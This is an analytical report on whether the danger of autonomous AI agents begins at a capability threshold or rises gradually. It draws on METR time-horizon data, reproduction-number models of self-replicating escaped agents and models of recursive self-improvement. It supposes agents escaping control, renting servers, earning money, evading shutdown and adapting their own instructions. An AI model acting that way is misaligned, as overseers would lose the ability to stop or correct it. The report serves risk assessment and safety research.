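# Whether dangerous AI autonomy begins at a threshold or rises by degrees

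## What is in dispute and the terms needed to follow it

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser or a terminal. Agents now finish some software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a working day. People who study agents disagree about how the risk of losing control of them grows as the tasks get longer. Some expect agents to reach a point where they could keep themselves running without human help, and think the risk would then become different in kind. Others think the risk rises gradually and depends as much on where and how people run the agents as on how capable the agents are.

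Suppose an evaluator estimates a new model's time horizon at 16 hours, which means roughly that it completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. Two readers of the result disagree about a successor with a 40-hour horizon. The first thinks a model that can do a full week of skilled work might rent servers, earn the money to pay for them and recover from setbacks, and that nobody could then be sure of stopping it. The second expects the successor to behave much like the current model but fail less often, and is more concerned with which passwords it will have and who will monitor it.

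This case is partly real, and the two readers could be arguing about the same model without knowing it. In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart. At the same time, it warned on the chart's page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a commentary on the same model, argued that the model's horizon probably exceeds 40 hours, because Anthropic had reported that it completed two of three AI research tasks that would take a human expert longer than that.

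### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability (50% unless another figure is given), measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. Nearly all of its 170 tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. One 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and one eight-hour task is to make a tool that simulates financial trades run much faster.

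Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of these tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives one very slow attempt less pull than the ordinary average would. Where no usable human time existed, researchers estimated one. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers scored every attempt as a pass or a failure. For each model they fitted a curve that gives the probability of success on a task of human length *t*:

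$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

The fit estimates two numbers for each model, *h* and *β*. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *β* determines how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) explained that the horizon for any other success rate *p* is *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*), so the 80% horizon is *h*(1/4)^(1/*β*).

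Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A ratio of five corresponds to a slope of about 0.86. With that slope, the 16-hour model in the example has an 80% horizon of about three hours and a 31% chance of completing a 40-hour task, while its successor has a 50% chance. That gap looks modest, which supports the second reader's view. But the curve describes success at tasks, and a difference of 19 percentage points on week-long work may or may not determine whether an agent can survive on its own. The curve would also be smooth whatever the data, because logistic functions always are.

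A horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, though people often take it for the time an agent can run unattended. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. This matters for the dispute because it isn't obvious what sort of task an agent would face in keeping itself running. If the work is mostly short chores, such as paying a bill or restarting a server, the agent may not need a long horizon. If it is a long effort in which each step depends on what went wrong in the previous one, the horizon is closer to the right measure.

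A horizon also depends on the kind of work. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026) about its limits, put horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. An agent that has to open accounts on websites would do a lot of visual computer use. Success rates also vary widely within one company. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs and 25% of those in writing code for serving models. The METR author called speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", partly because every task in the suite is self-contained, while most projects of that length need collaboration.

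### What it means to lose control

Loss of control here means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer stop, correct or contain what it does. There is no agreed definition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, compared a range of definitions and found that they differ even on whether the loss must be permanent. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, while the definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models does not require the loss to be irreversible.

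They proposed placing cases on two axes, severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt). "Deviation", at the low end, causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is as severe and permanent as human extinction.

A self-sustaining agent persists without human help by obtaining the computing power and money it needs to keep running and replace its losses. An agent that copies itself to a second server but stops running on both when the operator's credit card expires is not self-sustaining. A self-sustaining agent might do very little damage for a long time, and would then rank high on persistence and low on severity.

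Whether any of this happens depends on a model's capability (whether it can do the thing), propensity (whether it would) and opportunity (whether it is able to where it runs). For example, a model might know how to rent a server but never try, or try on every run but be confined to a test machine with no network connection. Stix and colleagues call capability and propensity intrinsic factors, and focus on extrinsic ones because the intrinsic ones are not yet well understood. They also point out that an ordinary malfunction could trigger a loss of control, so propensity has to cover faults as well as anything resembling a goal.

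In this report, deployment context covers the permissions, access, oversight, number of copies and surrounding defences under which a model runs. Stix and colleagues use the phrase more narrowly, for the intended use and the environment, and treat permissions and available resources separately. A time horizon is a partial measure of capability and gives no information about propensity or deployment context.

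### The two views

*L*(*h*, *c*) is the probability that people lose control, over some fixed period, of agents with time horizon *h* in deployment context *c*. Propensity, or what models tend to do, has to stay fixed, because a change in it would be mistaken for an effect of longer horizons. On the threshold view, *L* either jumps to a higher level at some horizon *h*\* or has a kink there, meaning that it abruptly starts to climb faster. On the continuum view, no such horizon exists, and a change in *c* moves the whole curve up or down.

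The strongest argument for a threshold concerns what happens after something has gone wrong. An agent that depends on its operator for computing power and money won't run for long once the operator notices, though the operator may notice late and the damage may be serious. Self-sustaining agents don't have this dependence, so whether they spread depends on their reproduction number, *R*, the average number of new running copies that one agent brings about before it is shut down. A population of agents shrinks at an *R* of 0.9 and grows at 1.1, so a small gain in skill could separate an episode that dies out from one that doesn't. Kwa and colleagues list self-replication and adaptation outside human control among the dangerous things sufficiently capable AIs could do. They also could not rule out that a system able to complete month-long tasks even half the time might be capable of catastrophic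 harm, though they had picked a month mainly with economic value in mind.

Someone who thinks the danger rises by degrees can accept the arithmetic of *R* and still doubt that any particular time horizon marks a threshold. Surviving without help takes many abilities: passing identity checks, earning money, moving to new machines before defenders shut down the old ones, and repairing faults. Models may acquire these at different times and fail at each a little less often with every generation, while defenders improve too. An agent also doesn't need to sustain itself to do great harm. One with an administrator's password to a hospital network, and nobody reading its logs, could do such harm in an afternoon. On this view, a thousand unmonitored copies of a model with a 16-hour horizon may well be more dangerous than a model with a 40-hour horizon in a sealed test environment.

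The two views overlap. A defender of the threshold can agree that context matters and let the critical horizon, *h*\*, rise as defences improve. Stix and colleagues describe something of this kind, a "state of vulnerability" in which advanced systems have, or could get, enough resources, permissions and capabilities to cause loss of control as soon as a malfunction or misaligned goal sets it off. A defender of the continuum can agree that the curve may be steep. They still disagree about whether the curve breaks at some horizon when the context stays the same. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sketches risk rising with capability, but the sketch doesn't settle the question, because it allows both for long periods of potential catastrophe and for severe risks that emerge suddenly, and its curves are labelled as illustrative only.

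### Thresholds in the world, in the measurement and in the rule

So far, "threshold" has meant a point where the risk itself jumps or its rate of increase changes abruptly. People also use the word for a jump in test results and for a line set in a policy, and they often shift from arguing about one of these to arguing about another.

The 16-hour figure in the opening case depends on the tasks used to measure it. In the spring of 2026, METR's suite had about 230 tasks and none longer than 30 hours, so it could do little to distinguish between the strongest models. Changing the tasks, however, can change what is measured. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January 2026, it acknowledged a slight change in the quantity being estimated. It changed the tasks again in November with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According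 to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this update added far longer and more open-ended tasks. A jump between results from before and after such a change could come from the models or from the tasks.

How a model's horizon is calculated can also determine whether it crosses a threshold. METR averages only the successful human attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that accounting for the failed ones raises horizons by 28 to 47%. If that correction held at the top of the range, a model that METR puts at 30 hours would have a horizon between 38 and 44 hours, which could be on either side of the 40-hour mark. METR's own note gives a reason to lower horizons instead. The lengths of the longest tasks in a noisy set are probably overestimates, and one rough correction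 lowers the leading models' horizons by about 30%.

The time-horizon scale may be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates how the difficulty of tasks for AI varies with the time they take humans, and finds that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A model improving at a steady pace would seem to leap from 2-minute tasks to 30-minute ones. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes the broader argument that no scale exists on which each extra unit always means the same gain in ability, so describing progress as big leaps or small increments has no clear basis.

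If Lewis is right, the threshold view needs to distinguish a true jump in *L* from a steep rise. A different scale on the horizontal axis can flatten a steep rise, but no continuous rescaling can remove a jump. "Risk shoots up after 40 hours" is therefore a weaker claim than it sounds, unless it means a jump. The opposite error is also possible, because a suite with no tasks about getting money or servers could show smooth progress past a real threshold.

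A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance in a policy, at which stronger safeguards are required. It is usually part of an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place before work continues. A red line is a behaviour, capability or outcome declared unacceptable in all circumstances.

None of these needs a sudden jump in risk to justify it. The danger of driving rises smoothly with speed. A car at 60 km/h carries 44% more kinetic energy than the same car at 50, with no jump in between. Towns still set a limit of 50 because drivers can read their speed off a dial, police can check it, and everybody knows the limit beforehand. Outside a school, the same town may choose 30 for the same cars and drivers because the surroundings differ. Even when a danger does begin sharply, the rule need not sit at that point. Ice on a lake gives way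 at some load, but nobody on the shore knows that load exactly, so a sensible warden closes the lake well before it is reached. A policy can therefore draw a line where risk rises smoothly, and the line isn't evidence that the danger starts there.

### Where the autonomy line came from

The idea of a threshold specifically for autonomy took shape in 2023. ARC Evals, which became METR that December, tested whether agents built on language models could obtain resources and copy themselves to new machines, an ability it called autonomous replication. The first company safety policies followed, starting in late 2023. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky (2024) calls such predefined thresholds tripwires and dates the first major discussion of them to the same period.

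By the end of 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published relatively detailed frameworks. Karnofsky counted autonomy among the four domains that nearly all such proposals covered, and described it as the ways models could create or accumulate significant resources without humans in the loop. His own six candidate tripwires include automating AI research but not self-sustaining operation as such. He left out some capabilities because another tripwire seemed to give good early warning of them. He observed that the companies had not explained how they chose their thresholds.

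## Theory: when a population of AI agents could sustain itself

Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, *R*, to tell whether an infection will spread or die out. The same number gives a good reason for drawing a line at autonomy, whatever the companies' own reasons were. For escaped agents, *R* identifies a point where the risk changes in kind, but that point is not a level of capability.

### A model of agents that copy themselves

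Suppose some agents are running outside anyone's control. Each one starts an average of *b* new copies a week, and defenders shut agents down at a rate of *d* per agent per week, so an agent lasts 1/*d* weeks on average. *R*, the average number of copies an agent starts before it is shut down, is therefore *b*/*d*. Mathematicians call this model a birth-death process.

A lineage is one escaped agent together with all its descendants. When *R* is below 1, every lineage eventually dies out, and its average size follows from counting generations. The founder starts *R* copies on average, those copies start *R*² between them, and so on:

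$$1 + R + R^2 + R^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

Above 1, some lineages never die out. Let *x* be the probability that a lineage does. Either defenders shut the founder down before it has copied itself, which has probability *d*/(*b* + *d*), or it makes a copy first, and then two independent lineages both have to die out:

$$x = \frac{d}{b+d} + \frac{b}{b+d}\,x^2$$

The solutions are 1 and 1/*R*. When *R* is above 1, the probability of extinction is 1/*R*, so a lineage survives with probability 1 − 1/*R*. If 20 agents escape independently, the episode ends only if all their lineages die out, which has probability (1/*R*)²⁰. The values of *R* below are illustrations, not estimates for any existing model.

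| *R* | Average size of a lineage | Chance that one lineage survives | Chance that at least one of 20 survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | no limit | 9% | 85% |
| 1.5 | no limit | 33% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | no limit | 50% | over 99.9% |

### How sharp the line is

The change in kind at an *R* of 1 is real. If defenders carry on as before and nothing else changes, every outbreak eventually ends at an *R* of 0.9, but one in eleven never ends at 1.1.

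However, very little changes when *R* reaches 1, because the harm is already large just below it. At an *R* of 0.99, lineages average 100 agents, but about half end with the founder and a few run into the thousands. Repeated escapes also add up. If ten agents escape every week and each lasts a week on average, about 100 will be running at any time when *R* is 0.9, and about 1,000 when it is 0.99. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, proved that when the supply of new escapees keeps growing, the number running can grow without limit even though every lineage eventually dies out.

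Just above the line, survival is still rare. A single lineage has a 1% chance at an *R* of 1.01, so the curve leaves zero at a kink and doesn't jump. Even the kink appears only if one waits forever. *L*, the probability of losing control, refers to a fixed period, and the chance that a lineage is still running after *t* weeks is

$$P(t) = \frac{b-d}{b - d\,e^{-(b-d)t}}$$

When *d* is one per week, a lineage has a 1.4% chance of lasting a year at an *R* of 0.99, 1.9% at 1 and 2.4% at 1.01. These are nearly the same situation for someone planning for the next year. The difference becomes large over a century, by which time lineages with an *R* below 1 will have died out, while some of those with an *R* above 1 will still exist.

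When many agents escape, the chance of long-run survival rises much more steeply with *R*. With a thousand independent starts, the chance that some lineage survives forever is zero at an *R* of 1 and almost 100% at 1.01. This is the closest the model comes to a jump, and it depends on how many agents people deploy as well as on what each agent can do.

Past outbreaks would also be poor evidence of whether *R* is above or below 1. In a birth-death process, the lineages that die out at an *R* of 1.1 behave exactly like lineages at 0.91, and both kinds average 11 agents. At an *R* of 1.1, ten outbreaks in a row would die out 39% of the time, so seeing ten die out should not make a defender feel safe.

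### Why the line is not a time horizon

*R* depends only partly on what agents can do. The copying rate *b* rises as agents become more capable, as computing power gets cheaper, and as developers release open weights, the files that let anyone run a model on their own machines. The shutdown rate *d* depends on cloud companies, banks, security teams and the police. If they double *d*, agents have to double *b* to keep *R* the same. Tests of whether models can copy themselves provide information about *b* but almost none about *d*.

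The curve that METR fits to its test results can show how far this moves a critical horizon. Suppose, for illustration, that starting one new copy would take a skilled person 40 hours, and that an agent makes 2.5 attempts on average before somebody shuts it down. *R* then reaches 1 when 40% of attempts succeed. With the slope of 0.86 from the earlier example, that requires a horizon of about 25 hours. If defenders work twice as fast, the agent gets 1.25 attempts on average and must succeed at 80% of them for *R* to reach 1, which requires a horizon of about 200 hours. If defenders double their speed again, *R* stays below 1 at any horizon, even if every attempt succeeds.

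Any critical horizon therefore depends on the world's defences. METR was pessimistic about these, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of its analysis of rogue agents. It found no decisive barrier to such agents multiplying to the point where they had the computing resources of thousands or millions of human-equivalents, and it thought hidden clusters of machines would make shutdown impractical. In the model's terms, METR expected that agents could achieve a high *b* against a low *d*. That may be right, but it is a judgement about the economy and law enforcement as much as about AI, and we can't infer when *R* will pass 1 from METR's failure to find a barrier.

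### Agents that run on other people's models

Some agents might need much less capability to spread. A "personality self-replicator" consists of little more than a few text files holding its instructions, character and memory. A free software framework sends this text to a commercial model and carries out the replies. OpenClaw, an open-source framework that became very popular early in 2026, works this way. The files that distinguish one such agent from another total about 50 kilobytes, whereas the weights of a leading model might fill a terabyte, and their owner guards them. Such an agent can spread without copying the model, so its *b* could be fairly high at a modest time horizon.

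Its *d* could be high too. It has to pay for every request it sends, and a company that learned to recognise its traffic could cut off all the copies at once. Recognising it may be hard, because the agent looks like one customer among millions. As long as models that anyone can download do worse at long tasks than the best commercial ones, a few companies could stop it. They will lose that advantage once downloadable models are good enough to keep an agent going.

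How these two effects balance is unclear. Such agents might well pass an *R* of 1 earlier than agents that carry their own weights, but also be easier to push back below it. The damage would probably resemble that of a computer virus, with fraud, spam and wasted computing power.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

The birth-death model assumes that agents are independent and unchanging, with constant rates of copying and shutdown. Real populations would violate all of these assumptions, in some ways that would help the agents persist and others that would hinder them.

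A population's chance of survival depends on how evenly its agents reproduce. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) simulated populations in which each agent had eight chances to start another. No population escaped when agents averaged 0.9 successors, but 21% did at an average of 1.1, compared with 9% in the birth-death model. More escaped in the simulation because only 31% of agents left no successor, rather than the model's 48%. The threshold is an average of one successor per agent in both the simulation and the model.

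Cooperation can make a population's ability to sustain itself depend on its size. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, first modeled independent agents and found, as in the birth-death model, a critical success rate for each agent that doesn't depend on how many there are. They then let the agents work together on each attempt to add members, so that larger groups succeed more often. This produced what ecologists call a strong Allee effect, in which a small population shrinks and a large one with identical members grows.

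In their model the chance that a joint attempt by *N* agents succeeds is

$$p(N) = 1 - (1 - p_{\text{ref}})\left(\frac{N}{N_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{-\beta}$$

where *p*<sub>ref</sub> is the success rate at a tested size *N*<sub>ref</sub>, and *β*, which has nothing to do with the slope in METR's curve, sets how much a group gains from being larger. In their illustrative case, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time and need 20% to make up for losses. *R* is therefore 0.5, and a laboratory testing those 16 would see the group dwindle quickly. With *β* at 0.035, each doubling of the group removes only about 2.4% of the remaining chance of failure. That is enough for the same model to take off once there are 463 agents.

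This gives the threshold view a sharp line, but people could cross it by deploying more copies of a model that had passed its tests. Nobody knows where the line is, and the formula gives very different results for different inputs. A *β* of 0.07 lowers the critical number to 86, while doubling the loss rate raises it to about 1.7 million. Crawley and Tanaka present this as a toy model and do not claim that current populations are near such a line. They do find it worrying that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents together on a mathematics problem, while its published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity-related tasks cover at most 16.

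Their model also assumes that larger groups are no easier to catch and never run short of machines to use. Crowding would lower *R*. If *R* starts at 1.5 and falls in proportion to the share of suitable machines still available, it reaches 1 when a third of them have been occupied or repaired. The population then stops growing but persists, as many infections do. A larger population might also attract attention, which would raise *d* just as cooperation was raising *b*.

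A population of agents can shrink even when its average *R* is above 1, if setbacks hit many copies at once. Suppose *R* alternates between 2 in one generation and 0.4 in the next, because a supplier periodically cuts off all the copies that use its model. The average is 1.2, but the population shrinks by a fifth every two generations, since 2 × 0.4 is 0.8.

Adaptation is the most troubling omission because it can raise a lineage's *R* from below 1 to above 1. Suppose agents have an *R* of 0.9, but one copy in a hundred is a variant with an *R* of 1.5, perhaps because an agent edited its own instructions in a way that happened to help. Every lineage would die out without the variant, but about 2% survive with it, and 20 separate escapes have a 37% chance of leaving at least one survivor. Defenders adapt too, and nobody knows which side would learn faster, so measuring *R* for the agents as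 released gives only its starting value.

### Irreversibility

People often also claim that nobody could undo the escape of self-sustaining agents. The forum post *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* describes AI development as very positive overall until systems can replicate and adapt by themselves, which it calls a point of no return.

An *R* above 1 doesn't mean it is too late to stop the population. A thousand agents with an *R* of 1.1 will practically never die out by luck. But if they last a week on average and defenders double the shutdown rate *d*, *R* drops to 0.55 and the expected number falls to about one within eight weeks. It is too late only if nobody can raise *d* far enough, for long enough, by means people will accept. There is some reason to worry that defenders couldn't keep *d* high for long enough. In 2021 police in eight countries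 seized the servers of Emotet, a criminal malware network, and made arrests, but it was spreading again within a year. Emotet is an imperfect comparison, though, because the people running it could rebuild it on purpose.

If the premise holds, a mistake does more damage even if it is no more likely. Suppose the chance of an escape is 1% a year both before and after recall becomes impossible, and the damage is 1 unit if people can recall the agents and 1,000 if they can't. The expected annual damage rises from 0.01 to 10, but *L* stays the same if it counts only how often control fails. Grey and Segerie add a reason that doesn't depend on expected values. Societies usually make dangerous technologies safer by learning from accidents, and nobody can do that after an accident that ends in existential catastrophe.

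This is a good argument for caution in advance, but its strength depends on how much harm the agents would do. Agents that could never be removed but only sent spam would be tolerable. Recall is also unlikely to go from easy to impossible suddenly. It would become more disruptive as defenders had to wipe more machines and switch off more services that people rely on, so irreversibility may itself develop gradually. A population in hiding might also fall steadily behind the models that laboratories were building, unless the laboratories slowed down.

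A reply under the same post disputes that self-replication deserved this much weight. According to the reply, researchers introduced it mainly as a benchmark, because it roughly tracks other dangers and is easier to measure, and readers later mistook it for a threat in its own right. If so, the ability to self-replicate is evidence that a model is generally dangerous, but weaker evidence that danger begins with that ability.

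### AI research that feeds on itself

A different feedback loop could also produce a change in kind. AI systems now help with AI research, so better models might speed up the development of even better ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when this process would become self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.

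Their model follows algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which goes up when developers need less computing power to train a model of given ability. Past gains in *A* affect new gains (*Ȧ*) in two ways. They can make further ideas easier or harder to find, and they make AI capability (*C*) greater, which helps with the research. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Acceleration sustains itself if

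$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

If the total is below 1, growth continues but slows. At exactly 1 growth is exponential, and above 1 the growth rate keeps rising. As with *R*, the long-run outcomes are completely different, but totals just below and just above 1 are hard to tell apart at first. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, growth would be 11% slower than at the start with a total of 0.95, and 12% faster with a total of 1.05.

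Cunningham and colleagues quantified the condition using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one measure of capability. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and took an elasticity of capability to efficiency of about 6.5 from Epoch's data. On these figures, the loop sustains itself if one more point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

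The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported working about four times faster with Claude. That comes to 9% a point over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it appears to be getting stronger.

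That conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests, because the inputs are uncertain enough to put the present on either side of the threshold. One of the estimates they collected puts yearly progress in efficiency at tenfold, counting every stage of development and not just the first stage of training. If that replaces the threefold figure and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, which 9% already exceeds. But if AI has only doubled the engineers' productivity, which is the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the gain is about 4% a point, below both thresholds.

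AI might also cross the threshold only temporarily. It may be good at improving some parts of training and poor at others, and once the easy parts are cheap, the hard parts account for most of the cost. And software that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", and list shortages of computing power, data and human judgement as reasons a spurt could end.

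This loop would run inside companies, on their computers and with their staff present, so a self-sustaining acceleration is not in itself a loss of control. It would add to the danger mainly through speed. Defenders could respond if agents' copying rate took ten years to rise from half the shutdown rate to twice it, but if the rise took a few months, they might not notice until it had happened. It is uncertain how much the loop would raise the copying rate, because Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely at first in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics. Agents would probably get better at repairing and moving their own code well before they became equally good at earning money or passing identity checks.

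## Theory: why the chance of failure and harm may rise smoothly

An agent that had to earn money, rent servers and pass identity checks would need to get many steps right in a row. If it can make a mistake at any step, its chance of finishing falls as the job gets longer and rises as it makes fewer mistakes, without a sudden jump at any level of skill. This is the simplest argument for the continuum view, and people have checked a mathematical version of it against METR's data.

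### A constant chance of failing

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, counting the minutes a skilled person would need. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. If it stays constant, success declines with task length as a radioactive sample decays with time, and the horizon *h* is the agent's half-life:

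$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Ord used this to explain why an agent with a one-day horizon can't reach a two-day horizon just by doing a day's work twice. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The formula suits a task with many steps, all of which have to succeed. Dividing the task differently doesn't change the total risk, so six 10-minute pieces carry the same risk as one hour-long piece. Ord drew the curve over METR's results for six agents and judged that it fitted about as well as METR's own curve, though it has one adjustable number instead of two. He called the result suggestive and asked for formal tests.

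An agent with a 16-hour horizon has a 0.1% chance of completing a 160-hour project, which is about a month of skilled work. With an 80-hour horizon the chance is 25%, and with a 160-hour horizon it is 50%. The chance doesn't jump at any particular horizon, but it rises quickly, from 1% to 50% as the horizon grows from 24 hours to 160. If horizons doubled every four months, that growth would take 11 months, and a company that reviewed its safeguards once a year could easily mistake the rise for a jump.

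### What large numbers of attempts add

A 0.1% chance of success is still a concern if many agents try, because with 1,000 independent attempts the chance of at least one success is about 62%. An agent needs a horizon of 160 hours to have an even chance of completing the 160-hour project in a single attempt. For an even chance of at least one success, the required horizon falls to 41 hours with ten attempts, 15 hours with a thousand, and 8 hours with a million.

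The danger point therefore moves with the number of agents, as one would expect on the continuum view. But on this model, going from a thousand attempts to a million only halves the horizon that the agents need, so doubling the horizon has about the same effect as a thousandfold increase in copies.

Real attempts are also far from independent. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is close to GPT-5's horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same tendency across METR's data. The runs were all successes or all failures in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with the roughly 60% expected if an agent's chances depended only on the length of the task.

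Repeating the same attempt therefore adds less to the chance of success than the 62% suggests, and varying the attempts adds more. Suppose one escape plan in a thousand always works and the rest never do. If a thousand agents all try the same randomly chosen plan, the chance that any of them escapes is 0.1%. If each agent picks its own plan at random, the chance is about 63%. Copies of one model with the same instructions would probably choose similar plans.

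### How the half-life model did against the data

The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is 0.322 times its 50% horizon, since ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's figures were 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25, and Ord thought the difference was within the noise. The prediction was further off for Claude Opus 4.5. METR put its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

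Some of that gap may come from how METR fits its curve. Strong models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and METR's curve can fit these failures only by flattening everywhere, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon almost doubled. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both corrections applied in full to Opus 4.5, its predicted 80% horizon would be about 60 minutes and its measured one 54. That is the most favorable case for the theory, though, and Kwa and colleagues measured 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, whereas the theory implies about three times.

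Differences between tasks probably explain much of the rest. Ord anticipated this in a footnote. If some tasks are easier per minute than others, the average over all of them no longer follows a single half-life. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 18 hours on 60% of tasks and of half an hour on the other 40%. Its success rate on tasks that last *t* hours is then

$$S(t) = 0.6 \times 2^{-t/18} + 0.4 \times 2^{-t/0.5}$$

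This gives an average success rate of 80% at 27 minutes and 50% at 4 hours 49 minutes, matching METR's two figures for Opus 4.5. The hazard is still constant within every task. The average drops quickly at short lengths, where the agent starts to fail the hard tasks, and slowly at longer ones, where nearly all its successes are on easy tasks.

This matters for dangerous projects because they are likely to be long. With a single half-life of 4 hours 49 minutes, an agent has about a one in ten billion chance of completing a 160-hour project. In the mixed case, the chance is about one in 800. An agent's average horizon is thus a poor guide to its chance of completing projects that suit it, and a criminal with a choice of projects would look for one that suits the agent.

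*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) estimated how much difficulty varies between tasks of the same length. Someone at METR, replying under the post, read off two 80% horizons for what was apparently Opus 4.5: 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty and 5 minutes for a task picked at random. METR's own figure was 42 minutes. METR had by then re-measured the agent's 50% horizon as 320 minutes, for which the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 103 minutes. That is close to the figure for a task of average difficulty, as one would expect if varied difficulty were the main reason METR's figure is lower. But a statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. With estimates ranging from 5 minutes to well over an hour, it is still unclear what the agent can do reliably.

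### Whether the hazard falls as a task goes on

Hamilton (2026) gave the model a second adjustable number. In a Weibull curve, which engineers use for parts that wear in or wear out, success is

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}$$

When *κ* is 1, this is Ord's model. When *κ* is lower, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton estimated *κ* at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans, which he took as a sign that people are better at correcting their errors. In February 2026, Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped his assumption that the hazard is constant.

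He may have given it up too soon. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve like METR's, with a slope of 1 or less, can always come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. The curve alone therefore can't show whether the hazard changes within a task, but repeated runs can help. If the hazard is constant, an agent is exactly as likely to complete a task in both of two runs as to complete a similar task twice as long in one run. An agent with a 10-hour horizon should then have a 5-hour horizon for two successes out of two. A falling hazard would make the second horizon shorter than 5 hours, and a rising hazard would make it longer.

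In METR's newer data, Zhao's median estimate corresponds to about 6.3 hours. None of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling hazard, and the hazard seemed to rise for five leading models in the older data. That last result is fragile, because it disappeared for leading models in the newer data when Zhao kept only the tasks with human completion times. The same pattern would also appear if tasks' difficulty for AI grew faster than the time they take people.

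There may be no hazard rate at all. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length like an opponent's chess rating, with longer tasks as stronger opponents, rather than modelling the task as a chain of steps. In the simplest version, an agent with horizon *h* succeeds at a task of length *t* with probability *h*/(*h* + *t*), which is METR's curve with a slope of 1.

Which of these is right matters little for tasks near an agent's horizon but a great deal for a 160-hour project. The last column below uses the slope of 0.86 from the earlier examples.

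| Horizon | Constant hazard | Weibull, *κ* = 0.6 | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 12% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 20% | 23% |
| 80 hours | 25% | 35% | 36% |
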